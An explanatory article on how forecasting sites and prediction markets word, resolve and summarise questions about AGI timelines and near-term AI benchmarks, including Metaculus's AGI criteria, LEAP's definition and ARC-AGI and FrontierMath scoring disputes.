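# Forecasting questions on AI progress and on whether AGI arrives within ten years

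## What a forecasting question is and who asks them about AI

A forecasting question is a question about the future with a deadline or range of dates and written rules for deciding the answer. People answer with probabilities, which they can check once the outcome is clear. Forecasters have long answered such questions about elections, wars and inflation. Many questions are now about artificial intelligence (AI), including how high the best system will score on some test by the end of the year, whether a song made by AI will enter the charts, and when somebody will build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means an AI system that matches humans across most cognitive work, but no single definition is generally accepted, so each question needs its own.

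### The parts of a question

A much-cited example is "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?", a question on Metaculus, a website where anyone may register and submit forecasts. According to its Metaculus page, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the question opened on 23 August 2020 and its range of dates runs to December 2199. A forecaster who expects AGI later than that, or never, can place probability beyond the end of the range.

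A forecasting question also has resolution criteria, the written rules that specify which outcome settles it and on what evidence. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies a question from another forecasting site, along with its criteria. A single unified system has to pass four tests, which include assembling a model car and holding a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine. A demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts can settle the question. The answer is the date on which the public first learned of the system and its abilities, even if the judges reach their verdict later.

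The last part is the current forecast, which Metaculus calls the community prediction. On 26 October 2026, this combined forecast of about 1,900 people was 8 November 2030, with a range from 26 March 2028 to October 2036.

The criteria take more work than the other parts. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, and gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, because two careful readers could disagree about whether it had happened. Many public claims about AI have the same defect. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. The claim has an event and a deadline but no criteria, so people can still disagree about whether it came true. Carefully worded questions sometimes fail too. Metaculus marks a question "ambiguous" when nobody can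 establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the wording does not cover them. Forecasters receive no score in either case.

### Yes/no, number and date

Forecasters answer a yes/no question with a single probability, which on Metaculus can be from 0.1% to 99.9%. One such question, which resolved No, was whether OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would claim within 30 days of releasing GPT-5 that the model was AGI.

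To answer a question about a number or a date, a forecaster has to spread probability over a range of values. On Metaculus, people do this by drawing one or more bell curves, and the site summarises the result with the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile. The middle half of the probability lies between the 25th and 75th percentiles. In October 2026, for instance, 755 forecasters were predicting the highest score that any system would reach before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a test made of abstract visual puzzles. Their median was 96.5%, and the middle half ran from 94.4% to 98.3%, which is a narrow range, as one would expect with about two months to go.

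The AGI forecast is far wider. It amounts to four equally likely possibilities:

- AGI arrives before 26 March 2028.
- It arrives between then and 8 November 2030.
- It arrives between November 2030 and October 2036.
- It arrives after October 2036, or never.

The forecast is skewed towards late dates, because the 25th percentile falls a little over two and a half years before the median and the 75th percentile nearly six years after it. Reporting that "Metaculus predicts AGI in 2030" is misleading, since 2030 is the median, the point by which the forecasters think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. They also give a one-in-four chance that it won't arrive before late 2036.

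Let F(t) be the probability that the event happens by date t. The median is the date at which F reaches 0.5, and the quartiles are the dates at which it reaches 0.25 and 0.75. The chance that the event falls between two dates a and b is F(b) − F(a). A date forecast therefore contains an answer to every yes/no question with the same criteria, because the probability of AGI by a given deadline is the value of F at that deadline.

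Yes/no questions with different deadlines also give points on F. Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money, has a set of yes/no contracts on whether OpenAI will announce that it has attained AGI. In April 2026, *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing of these contracts by the cryptocurrency wallet company Solflare, showed 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. These three points on F imply an 11% chance of an announcement during 2027, 18% during 2028 or 2029, and 56% for later or never. The median is after the end of 2029, but the contracts don't show how far after. They also concern what OpenAI announces, which is a different event from the one on Metaculus.

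Sites can show different dates for the same question because they summarise the distribution of forecasts differently. In April 2026, Manifold showed an "expected" date, which is an average, in the first half of 2036 for its copy of the Metaculus question. Two months later, Metaculus showed a median of February 2033. A small probability of very late dates makes the average later but barely changes the median. The two crowds may have disagreed, but some of the three-year gap probably comes from the choice of statistic.

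The AGI date forecast in June is also more than two years later than the one forecast in October, though the question was worded identically, so a forecast AGI date means little without the date it was recorded.

### Who asks

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus. Its forecasters don't bet money. They receive scores, compete on leaderboards and can win cash prizes in some tournaments. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* compares their motives to those of Wikipedia editors. Staff review proposed questions before they open and decide how they resolve.

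Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money. Traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read roughly as the event's probability. New questions can come from almost anywhere. *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* started from a remark that a podcast host made with low confidence, according to the market's description. The probability on a small Manifold market may be little more than the opinion of the last person to trade. In this market, one trader moved the price from 23% to 15% by spending 500 units of play money on No, half of the 1,000 that the site was offering to newcomers.

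Kalshi, which operates under US futures law, and Polymarket use real money, and in much larger amounts. In theory, betting real money makes people careful and attracts those who know something. Drew wrote in *When Will We Reach AGI*, a report for the technology news site The Information, that bets on one OpenAI model release had reached nearly $10 million, and that companies were rushing to stop employees from betting on confidential information. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on forecasting, argues that such insider trading is bad for other traders but good for anyone who only wants an accurate probability.

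The same column is more critical of what people bet on. In early 2026, sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, while questions such as whether current methods will lead to AGI were largely missing. Some of these questions have distant deadlines and others are hard to settle. Distant deadlines are a particular problem for markets because a bet that pays out in 2036 can tie up the buyer's money for ten years. Real-money markets are therefore most useful for AI questions that close within months. Kalshi's AGI contract depends on a company announcement because that is easy to verify.

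The Forecasting Research Institute chooses the respondents for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which started in June 2025 and is to run through 2028. Every month, the institute puts a new set of questions to more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, 60 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments), and about 1,400 members of the public. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) describes the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists also give reasons for their answers, which market prices don't include. Because the same people return, the institute can compare their early answers with what happened.

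AI Impacts, a research group, surveys many more AI researchers, but only every few years. These surveys come closest to the opinion of the field as a whole. But respondents answer quickly, few have any practice at forecasting the subject, and nobody ranks them afterwards by accuracy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that changing how a survey frames the question can move the median by ten to fifteen years, even when the milestone is defined the same way.

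Small modelling groups make their own forecasts instead of collecting them from a crowd. The best known is the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It divides the development of very capable AI into stages, estimates how long each will take and computes a distribution of dates from those estimates. Readers can inspect every assumption in such a model, which they can't do with a crowd's median. But the output depends on the judgement of a few people, and one doubtful assumption can shift the date by years.

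### Why people ask, and who uses the answers

The first of Metaculus' AGI questions opened on 18 January 2020. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), by a user listed as Anthony, sets out an easier version of the AGI milestone. One reason to put such a question to a crowd is that there is no earlier arrival of AGI to learn from. Metaculus considers forecasting most valuable where a problem is complex or where data are too scarce for an exact model. Another reason is accountability, because company leaders and commentators often make confident statements about AI and few face consequences for being wrong, whereas a forecaster on a public site leaves a record.

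Journalists and policy researchers use the answers to these questions. Metaculus says its AGI question is one of its most cited, points to news articles that quote it, and counts policymakers and researchers among its users. These are the company's claims about its own product, but the press citations are easy to verify. In the RAND report, Sarma and colleagues compare surveys, markets and models and find that all of them have moved towards earlier dates. On that basis, they advise US government agencies to include early AGI among the contingencies they plan for.

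The same report acknowledges that decision-makers have tended to underuse forecasts. One reason it gives is that an official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still does not know whether she can change that chance. The report proposes asking conditional questions, such as how the expected date of an event would change under a different investment policy. Metaculus already has a format for this, in which forecasters estimate the probability of one event both if another event happens and if it does not.

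### Forecasts, scenarios and targets

Public discussion of AGI mixes up three kinds of statements. A forecast attaches a probability to an event. A scenario describes how things might go, and its author need not think it likely. A target is a date by which a company hopes to achieve something.

Scenarios cause the most confusion, because a good one contains many dates and details, which make it easier to believe but less probable. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones did, the whole scenario has a chance of about 11%. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published a scenario called *AI 2027*, and many readers took the title for the group's prediction, although Kokotajlo's median date was later. Scenarios are useful for planning. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for plausible, serious contingencies without first agreeing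 on how probable they are.

LEAP ran into the difficulty when it turned scenarios into a forecasting question. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked its panelists what share of the panel would say, at the end of that year, that each description was the closest to reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and reworded it after readers objected. The readers were right, because an expected share of votes is not a probability. Somebody who expects a candidate to take 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win.

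A company's target gives forecasters another kind of information. A TechCrunch headline of 29 October 2025, which Metaculus displayed beside Anthony's question, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. He knows more about OpenAI's plans than any outside forecaster does, and the company will spend money to meet that date. But he also has investors to persuade and staff to recruit, and he attached no probability. Forecasters should take the target into account as evidence, but treating it as a forecast means assuming that the company meets its goals on time.

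### The ten-year window

Checking whether AGI arrives "within ten years" requires fixed dates and a definition of AGI. If the ten years start in December 2026, they end in December 2036. In the notation above, the probability that AGI arrives in that window is F(December 2036) − F(December 2026), where F comes from a forecast that uses the chosen definition.

The Metaculus forecast of 26 October 2026 implies a little over a 75% chance that AGI arrives by December 2036, because its 75% point falls just before then. The AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 had a median of 2047, which implies less than a 50% chance by December 2036. The survey is three years older, which accounts for some of the difference, but the two groups were also forecasting different events. The Metaculus forecasters were estimating when AI would pass four specific tests, while the researchers were estimating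 when machines would outperform humans at every task.

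## How questions about the arrival of AGI are worded and settled

Metaculus has two questions about when general AI will arrive. In late October 2025, the median forecast was 17 October 2027 on the question about "weakly general AI" and June 2033 on a question with harder criteria. About 1,700 people had answered one and 1,800 the other, on the same site at the same time, so the difference in criteria presumably explains most of the gap of five years and eight months.

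### The "weakly general AI" question

Anthony's question used to have a bolder title. An early copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, has no "weakly" in it. AGI there means a single unified software system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, judges exchange messages with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which.
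- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd questions, such as Winogrande. These depend on working out what a pronoun refers to. If a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, a human reader knows at once that "it" is the trophy.
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working only from images of the pages. The training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
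- Learn the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

AI systems had reached the scores for the two written tests by 2023. Google reported that year that its PaLM 2 model got about 91% on Winogrande, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave a score of 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, where 600 was the 75th percentile in 2016. The SAT result is not fully conclusive, because OpenAI supplied the questions as text, with images only where a question needed one, and outsiders can't easily check that a model trained on much of the internet saw fewer than ten SAT exams.

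Montezuma's Revenge is hard for a program that learns by trial and error, because the player has to do many things right before scoring any points. Researchers at Uber had beaten the game with an algorithm, Go-Explore, before Anthony's question opened. But Go-Explore needed far more than 100 hours of play, and it was a specialised program that could not hold a conversation or sit an exam.

The Turing test criterion is the difficult one to settle, because the Loebner contest no longer exists. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post from the early months of GPT-4, describes how the finals worked in 2018. In each of four 25-minute rounds, four judges each questioned a program and a person, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The last contest, in 2019, used a different format without judges. Anyone settling the question therefore has to rebuild the test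 first and decide, for example, how expert the judges should be.

The post's author considered this the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one, in which a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. A program can also give itself away by doing too well, for instance by knowing the exact population of Norway. The author doubted that existing chatbots were anywhere near silver, and could usually expose one with two minutes of questioning. Chatbots have since become harder to expose. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character, for the human in 73% of conversations. Those conversations lasted five minutes, however, and the judges weren't experts.

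The word "reliably" is also a problem, because even a program that imitates people perfectly would often fail. If each of the four judges can only guess, the program has an 11/16 (69%) chance of fooling at least two of them, so it would miss the silver medal in nearly a third of contests. After the first Loebner contest, Shieber (1993) argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that the competition had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. Anthony's question has the same faults because it uses the prize as its standard.

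Finally, a single system has to do all of this. Metaculus says a "unified" system should, for example, be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and identify objects while playing the game. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs behind one interface. The results above come from different systems under different conditions, so together they don't meet it.

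### The harder question

The other question sets a higher standard from the start, because its tasks need only be "completable by at least some humans". Manifold's copy of the criteria describes all four tests in detail.

In the two-hour Turing test, participants can send text, images and audio files, and the judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants. In the robotics test, the system must assemble the model car, a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 or an equivalent, with suitable hardware and written instructions. A system needs to succeed only once to pass either test.

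The knowledge test uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers 57 subjects from law to virology. The system must average 90% and score at least 75% in every subject. For the coding test, it must solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, another collection from Hendrycks' group. Only one answer per problem counts, which rules out generating many programs and picking the best.

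By late 2024, AI companies were reporting MMLU averages above 90%. The condition on individual subjects is harder to judge, partly because errors in the answer key could lower even a perfect system's score in the worst-affected subjects. APPS dates from 2021, and developers now tend to publish results on newer coding tests. To test the model car condition, someone would have to buy the kit, connect a robot to a general-purpose AI system and have it follow the instructions. A company has little commercial reason to do that, even if its system could succeed.

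The robotics test also makes this question depend on a different field of engineering. An AI system could do the work of every accountant, lawyer and programmer and still fail because its robot hand can't handle a small screw. A physical test would suit readers interested in factory work, but a question without one would be more useful to readers who want to know whether AI will take over AI research.

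### Demonstrations, developers' claims and committees

Each of the three ways to settle the harder question (a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers or a committee vote) can go wrong.

Demonstrations can mislead when the test is too easy. In June 2014, the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot, Eugene Goostman, had passed the Turing test. *No, the Turing test has not been passed* (2014), a post on a Harvard blog, compares the program's methods to those of Eliza, a chatbot from the 1960s. Goostman repeated the judges' statements with small substitutions, reacted to keywords and gave vague replies. The harder question has some protection against this because Metaculus staff must consider the Turing test well designed. But they would judge the design after learning the result, while people with points at stake argue for one answer or the other.

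A developer's statement is easier to produce than a demonstration but less reliable. A company that is raising money has a motive to make one, and the only safeguard is the requirement that the statement be "credible". The statement also has to address the listed criteria. A chief executive who announces AGI without mentioning the tests, such as the one involving a model Ferrari, has not met this requirement, but many people would expect the question to resolve anyway. The question could also fail to resolve when it should, because a company could have a system that would pass and not disclose it.

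The two Metaculus questions differ most in how they use a committee. For the easier question, the committee votes only if people dispute whether a system meets the criteria. For the harder question, a vote is a separate way to resolve it, and the text does not specify whether the three members must apply the four tests or may use their own idea of general AI. A vote could let the question resolve correctly if a plainly general system appears and nobody runs the tests, but it could also let two people's opinions decide a question that about 1,900 have forecast.

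The answer is the date the public first learned of the system. If the public learns of a model in 2026 and it passes the tests in 2028, the answer could be a date in 2026. The current forecast therefore includes some chance that the date has already passed.

### Definitions by work and by mental ability

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition starts from jobs. For its panel, LEAP, AGI is a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

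- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

A footnote in the institute's article describes the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top performance is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks could leave out whole occupations. Accounts of the survey that rely on the footnote therefore describe a different event.

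The institute asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. Settling this question doesn't depend on anyone running a test, but the panel is only due to continue through 2028. Any later vote would require the institute to extend the panel or appoint a successor.

In April and May 2026, the median expert put the probability of such a vote at 80%. If the vote happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Allowing for the chance that it never happens, the probabilities are about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly. The probability of AGI therefore reaches 50% some years after 2050. The Metaculus forecast for the harder question is far earlier, perhaps partly because a system could pass four fixed tests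 long before it surpassed nine in ten professionals in every office job.

Other definitions come without a date or a procedure for settling a question, but forecasters still have them in mind. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, lists several. One from 1997 covers systems usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed a five-level scale, from "Emerging", where a system matches unskilled people at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", where it beats all skilled people. ChatGPT was already "Emerging AGI" on that scale, so a question that used it to ask when AGI will arrive would need to name the level.

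*A Definition of AGI*, a paper by Hendrycks and many co-authors, builds a numerical scale from human cognitive abilities. The text of Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* explains that the scale compares a system with a well-educated individual, not with the combined expertise of all such people, and leaves physical skill and economic value to other measures. A system could score 100% and still have little effect on employment, or replace many office workers while scoring poorly on one of the abilities, such as long-term memory.

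### Announcements and judges

The main AGI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket depend on what a company announces, so traders there don't have to choose among these definitions. The rules for Kalshi's contract on OpenAI, as Solflare reproduces them, are very short and name OpenAI as the source that verifies the outcome.

A later, more carefully worded Kalshi contract covers any company. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the announcement must explicitly state that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't count. Private companies qualify if at least two of the listed news organisations have covered their profile or financing, a test that a great many start-ups meet. In June 2026 the price was 64% for an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. In April, the price for OpenAI alone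 before 2030 had been 44%. Traders on the broader contract are partly estimating how likely it is that some company will make an exaggerated claim to have AGI.

The procedure for settling Polymarket's version is less predictable. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* lists several possible sources of evidence but no rule for resolving conflicts between them. The contract settles through UMA, a system in which someone proposes an outcome and holders of a digital token vote if others dispute it. In early June 2026, the price was 12% and only about $78,000 had been traded.

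People are likely to have trouble agreeing on whether AGI has arrived, since they have disagreed over how to settle contracts on far simpler events. *It's Not On The House* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, describes how about $57 million was bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the 2026 Super Bowl. She appeared briefly in the background of the halftime show without a microphone, and the rules didn't make clear whether that counted. *When prediction markets fail*, by the investment firm a16z crypto, describes how more than $200 million went into a contract on whether the Ukrainian president would wear a suit. The first result was Yes, after several news outlets had described his outfit as a suit, but UMA token holders disputed it and the answer became No.

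On Manifold, the person who writes a market often also decides how it resolves. The market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* could resolve Yes only if "industry experts" agreed, but it didn't specify which experts or how many. One trader refused to bet on those terms because they considered industry experts biased. A judge can use common sense where a written rule would give a silly answer, but traders then have to predict the judge's decision as well as the technology's progress.

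### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, made several statements about AGI that differed in strength. Fried (2026) took the headline *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* from one of them. Brockman also predicted that people would later date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and added that it "might be about this model" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). When a journalist asked him directly whether OpenAI had reached AGI, he answered that for him personally, "we're there" (ynet, *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*, in Hebrew).

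Whether Astra is AGI depends on which definition one applies:

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question | Undecided | One system has to take all four tests under the stated conditions |
| Harder question, in Manifold's copy | Not shown | It needs the model car and the two-hour Turing test as well as written tests |
| LEAP | Almost certainly no | It must beat strong professionals in every non-physical occupation |
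| OpenAI's charter | Disputed | Nobody has measured "most economically valuable work" |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Undecided | Someone has to score it on the full set of cognitive abilities |
| Kalshi's OpenAI contract | Arguable | Brockman's personal view may or may not be an announcement by OpenAI |
| Kalshi's any-company contract | Probably no | The company has to claim AGI explicitly |

OpenAI's own results make it fairly clear that GPT-6 Astra doesn't meet LEAP's standard. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives its scores as 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, where a model has to automate a multi-step workflow. These percentages don't translate directly into human percentiles, but a system that fails so many office tasks is unlikely to beat a 90th-percentile professional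 in every office occupation, whatever it costs to run.

Astra's most impressive result doesn't settle any of the questions in the table. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, it scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it couldn't. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, said that even the higher score wasn't proof of AGI, because the puzzles are closed and rule-bound in ways that the real world isn't.

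How the Kalshi contracts settle depends on a few words. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, took Brockman to mean that Astra qualifies, and Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reported that he believed it met the bar. Business Standard notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Days earlier, according to Hindustan Times, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI a poorly defined term and at best an irrelevant marketing one. A trader holding Yes could argue that a company's president speaks for it at its own press briefing, while a trader holding No could reply that "for me personally" means he was speaking only for himself. The No side has the better case under the stricter contract, because "AGI era" and "might be" are the sort of near-claims its rules were meant to exclude. Under the short rules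 of the OpenAI contract, either side could win.

The Kalshi contracts depend on how OpenAI chooses to describe its product, so neither trader would need to know more about what Astra can do. Further testing could, however, change the answers in the other rows.

### Where the wording fails

A system could meet the Metaculus criteria without being general. Neither question forbids training one network on Winograd questions, SAT problems and Montezuma's Revenge. That network would count as "unified" if it could also talk about what it was doing, but it might be useless for anything else. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises a similar concern about the harder question, that a rigid model unable to develop new abilities might still pass. The market's price for "too weak" was 76%, but only a handful of people had traded, and its creator will settle it based on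 whether they feel comfortable calling the system that passes AGI.

In the opposite case, a general system exists but the question stays open because nobody runs the required tests on it. This seems the more likely problem now. Companies publicised Astra's results on computer use, office work, advanced mathematics, hacking and ARC-AGI-3, none of which is a test in either Metaculus question. Companies choose tests that show off a new model, and a puzzle about pronouns no longer does. The forecast then partly measures how long it will take for somebody to run the required tests.

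Joining conditions with "and" makes a question harder than any of its parts. If T₁ to T₄ are the dates on which AI first passes each test, the question can't resolve before the latest of them, so

P(all four by date t) ≤ the smallest of P(T₁ ≤ t), …, P(T₄ ≤ t).

If a forecaster gives each of the four tests a 50% chance of being passed by 2030, and the tests are independent, the chance that all four are passed by then is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, each test would need a chance of about 84%. The tests aren't independent, because better AI helps with all of them, so the true figure is between 6% and 50%. Requiring a single system to pass all four lowers it further. Forecasters who picture "AGI" and choose a date that feels right are likely to skip this calculation. LEAP's definition has the same structure with many more conditions, since a single occupation can keep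 it from being met.

A question's title can suggest something different from what its rules require. The early title of Anthony's question included "Artificial General Intelligence", although Metaculus described its bar as arguably somewhat lower than that of a companion question. Kalshi's contract is titled "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?", but traders are betting on an announcement. Some forecasters do read the rules, such as a trader on Manifold's weak AGI market who bet 500 units of play money on No, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. But nobody knows what share do, and a median gives forecasts based on the title the same weight as forecasts based on the rules. If half the crowd is forecasting when a system will pass four tests and the other half when machines will be able to do any job, the combined date doesn't describe either event.

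### Whether poor criteria are better than none

Written definitions of AGI are useful despite their problems, because a prediction that uses the term without defining it is hard to settle. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists the nine predictions for the following year from the 2026 edition of the *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field. One of them reads, in full, "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI.

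The prediction has no definition of AGI, no probability and no indication of who decides whether it came true. It is also unclear whether AGI is supposed to arrive during 2027 or by the end of it. Someone who accepts Brockman's view could already mark the prediction correct, while someone who uses LEAP's thresholds would probably mark it wrong at the end of 2027. The report's team will grade the prediction, as it does every year.

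The team deserves credit for grading itself in public, which few commentators do. Of 69 predictions since 2018, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. But the record also shows how loose wording allows generous grading. In 2021 the report predicted that smaller image-recognition models would match the best existing accuracy, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters. The team counted this as a hit because a model reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. Another prediction was that a large AI company would acquire a maker of specialised chips. The next year's edition changed this to "acquires or builds", and the team counted it as a hit too.

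Outsiders can tell when a prediction with numbers has been graded generously, as in the image-recognition example. The report predicted that a major retailer would get more than 5% of its online sales from AI agents while advertising spending on such agents reached $5 billion. The team found no evidence for either figure and recorded a miss. "AGI 2027" includes no figures, so nobody will be able to check its grade in this way.

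The Metaculus criteria have the same advantage. A reader who thinks the model Ferrari is irrelevant can ignore it and estimate when AI will pass the other three tests. If the question resolves because of a chatbot trained specifically to pass the tests, critics can point to the exact clause that allowed this, and the next author can write a better one. The harder question already uses a two-hour test that any competent group could organise, instead of the defunct Loebner format.

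## How questions about benchmarks and other near-term measures are worded and settled

Nobody can score a forecast about AGI until the question resolves, which may take decades. Forecasting sites therefore also ask questions about AI progress that close within months or a few years. Many are about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models. Others are about AI companies' revenue, how widely people use AI, the length of the tasks a model can complete, or whether a laboratory will announce that a model has crossed a danger threshold in its own safety policy.

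People can use questions that resolve soon to identify good forecasters while that information is still useful. These questions also let people who disagree about AGI compare their nearer-term predictions. If one forecaster expects AGI in 2029 and another in 2050, they will probably make different predictions about next year's models, and within a year one set of predictions may prove more accurate.

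To get an answer quickly, a question writer has to ask about something narrower than what people care about. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a call for questions about 2026, gives "Will Congress do a good job?" as an example of what not to send. A usable version would be whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on 1 December. The contest's equivalent for AI reasoning is the Metaculus question on the highest ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027.

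### What the ARC-AGI-2 question has to specify

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. According to ARC Prize (2025), at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts, and AI systems also get two attempts. The phrase "highest score achieved" in a question's title doesn't specify which puzzles count, who checks the score, how much running the system may cost, what help the system may have, or when it must get the result.

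**Task set and verification.** Anyone can download ARC-AGI's public puzzles, so developers can tune a system on them. ARC Prize runs systems itself on a "semi-private" set and has a fully private set for its competition. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* warns that developers report their own scores on the public sets and that ARC Prize can't confirm them.

In 2025, the answer to Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score >=50% in 2025?* depended on which kind of score counted. ARC Prize reported that the best entry in that year's competition solved 24% of the private set at $0.20 a task. In December the start-up Poetiq got 75% on the public set, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at just under $8 a task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Traders had already asked which score the market meant and concluded that only the competition's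 prize-winning entry counted, which had to be open source and run on about $50 of computing. On that reading the answer was No, though someone who had read only the title would have said Yes.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 system scored 75.7% on the older ARC-AGI-1 within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing (Willison, 2024). In a Manifold market on when AI would reach 85%, one trader argued for No because o3 had passed that score only by exceeding the market's cost limit.

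**Test set-up.** Developers often wrap a model in a scaffold, a program that prompts it repeatedly, runs its code and picks among its answers. The creator of Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* had to decide whether to allow scaffolds in late February 2026, when trading was well under way. A trader could therefore have correctly predicted how good AI would be at these puzzles and still have lost the bet. On 24 February the creator defined a "model" as a single integrated system, perhaps with one general scaffold, but without agents. A clarification the next day allowed general-purpose scaffolds such as Claude Code but not ones built for ARC-AGI. The best score the creator had noted was 84.6%, while a comment on Manifold mentioned a system that scored 97.9% on the public set but that nobody had yet run on the private one.

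The wording of a question's deadline can change its answer. A company might announce a score on 30 December 2026 that ARC Prize confirms in January. "Achieved before 2027" would seem to include that score, but "on the leaderboard at the end of 2026" would not. Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, leaves little room for such disputes. Its *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), about a 2,500-question exam called Humanity's Last Exam, specifies the web page and table column from which staff will read the answer, and the time at which they will read it (5pm Eastern).

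Even careful question writers can set rules that conflict. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* excluded any entry that the 2025 ARC competition disqualified. Its *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* made an exception for entrants who lost their place only because they refused to license their work as the rules required. The same entry could therefore have counted in the second question but not in the first.

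The median Metaculus forecast rose from 91.4% in March 2026, with 724 forecasters, to 96.5% in October. The March figure comes from a copy of the page that the reference site Longterm Wiki saved on the 20th. The scale in that copy runs from 54% to 100%. The lower end was presumably close to the record when the question was written, since a highest score can't fall. Only forecasts standing on 17 January counted towards the contest's prize money, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*. Later updates affected only Metaculus' ordinary leaderboards.

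### Tests that change after the question opens

An author can specify all of this and still lose control of the question, because somebody else owns the test.

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI maintains. Its hardest part, Tier 4, had 50 problems when it came out in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it published a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4. When OpenAI announced the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported that the model scored 98% on Tier 4.

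Suppose a question from July 2025 had been "Will any model score at least 90% on FrontierMath Tier 4 before 2027?" If the current version of the test counts, Astra's score settles it as Yes. If the 50 original problems count, the answer could well be No, since a model that solved 43 of them and failed seven because they were unanswerable as written would have scored 86%. Most people would prefer the corrected test because a score on faulty problems isn't very informative, but that choice would penalize forecasters who had examined the original problems and allowed for the errors.

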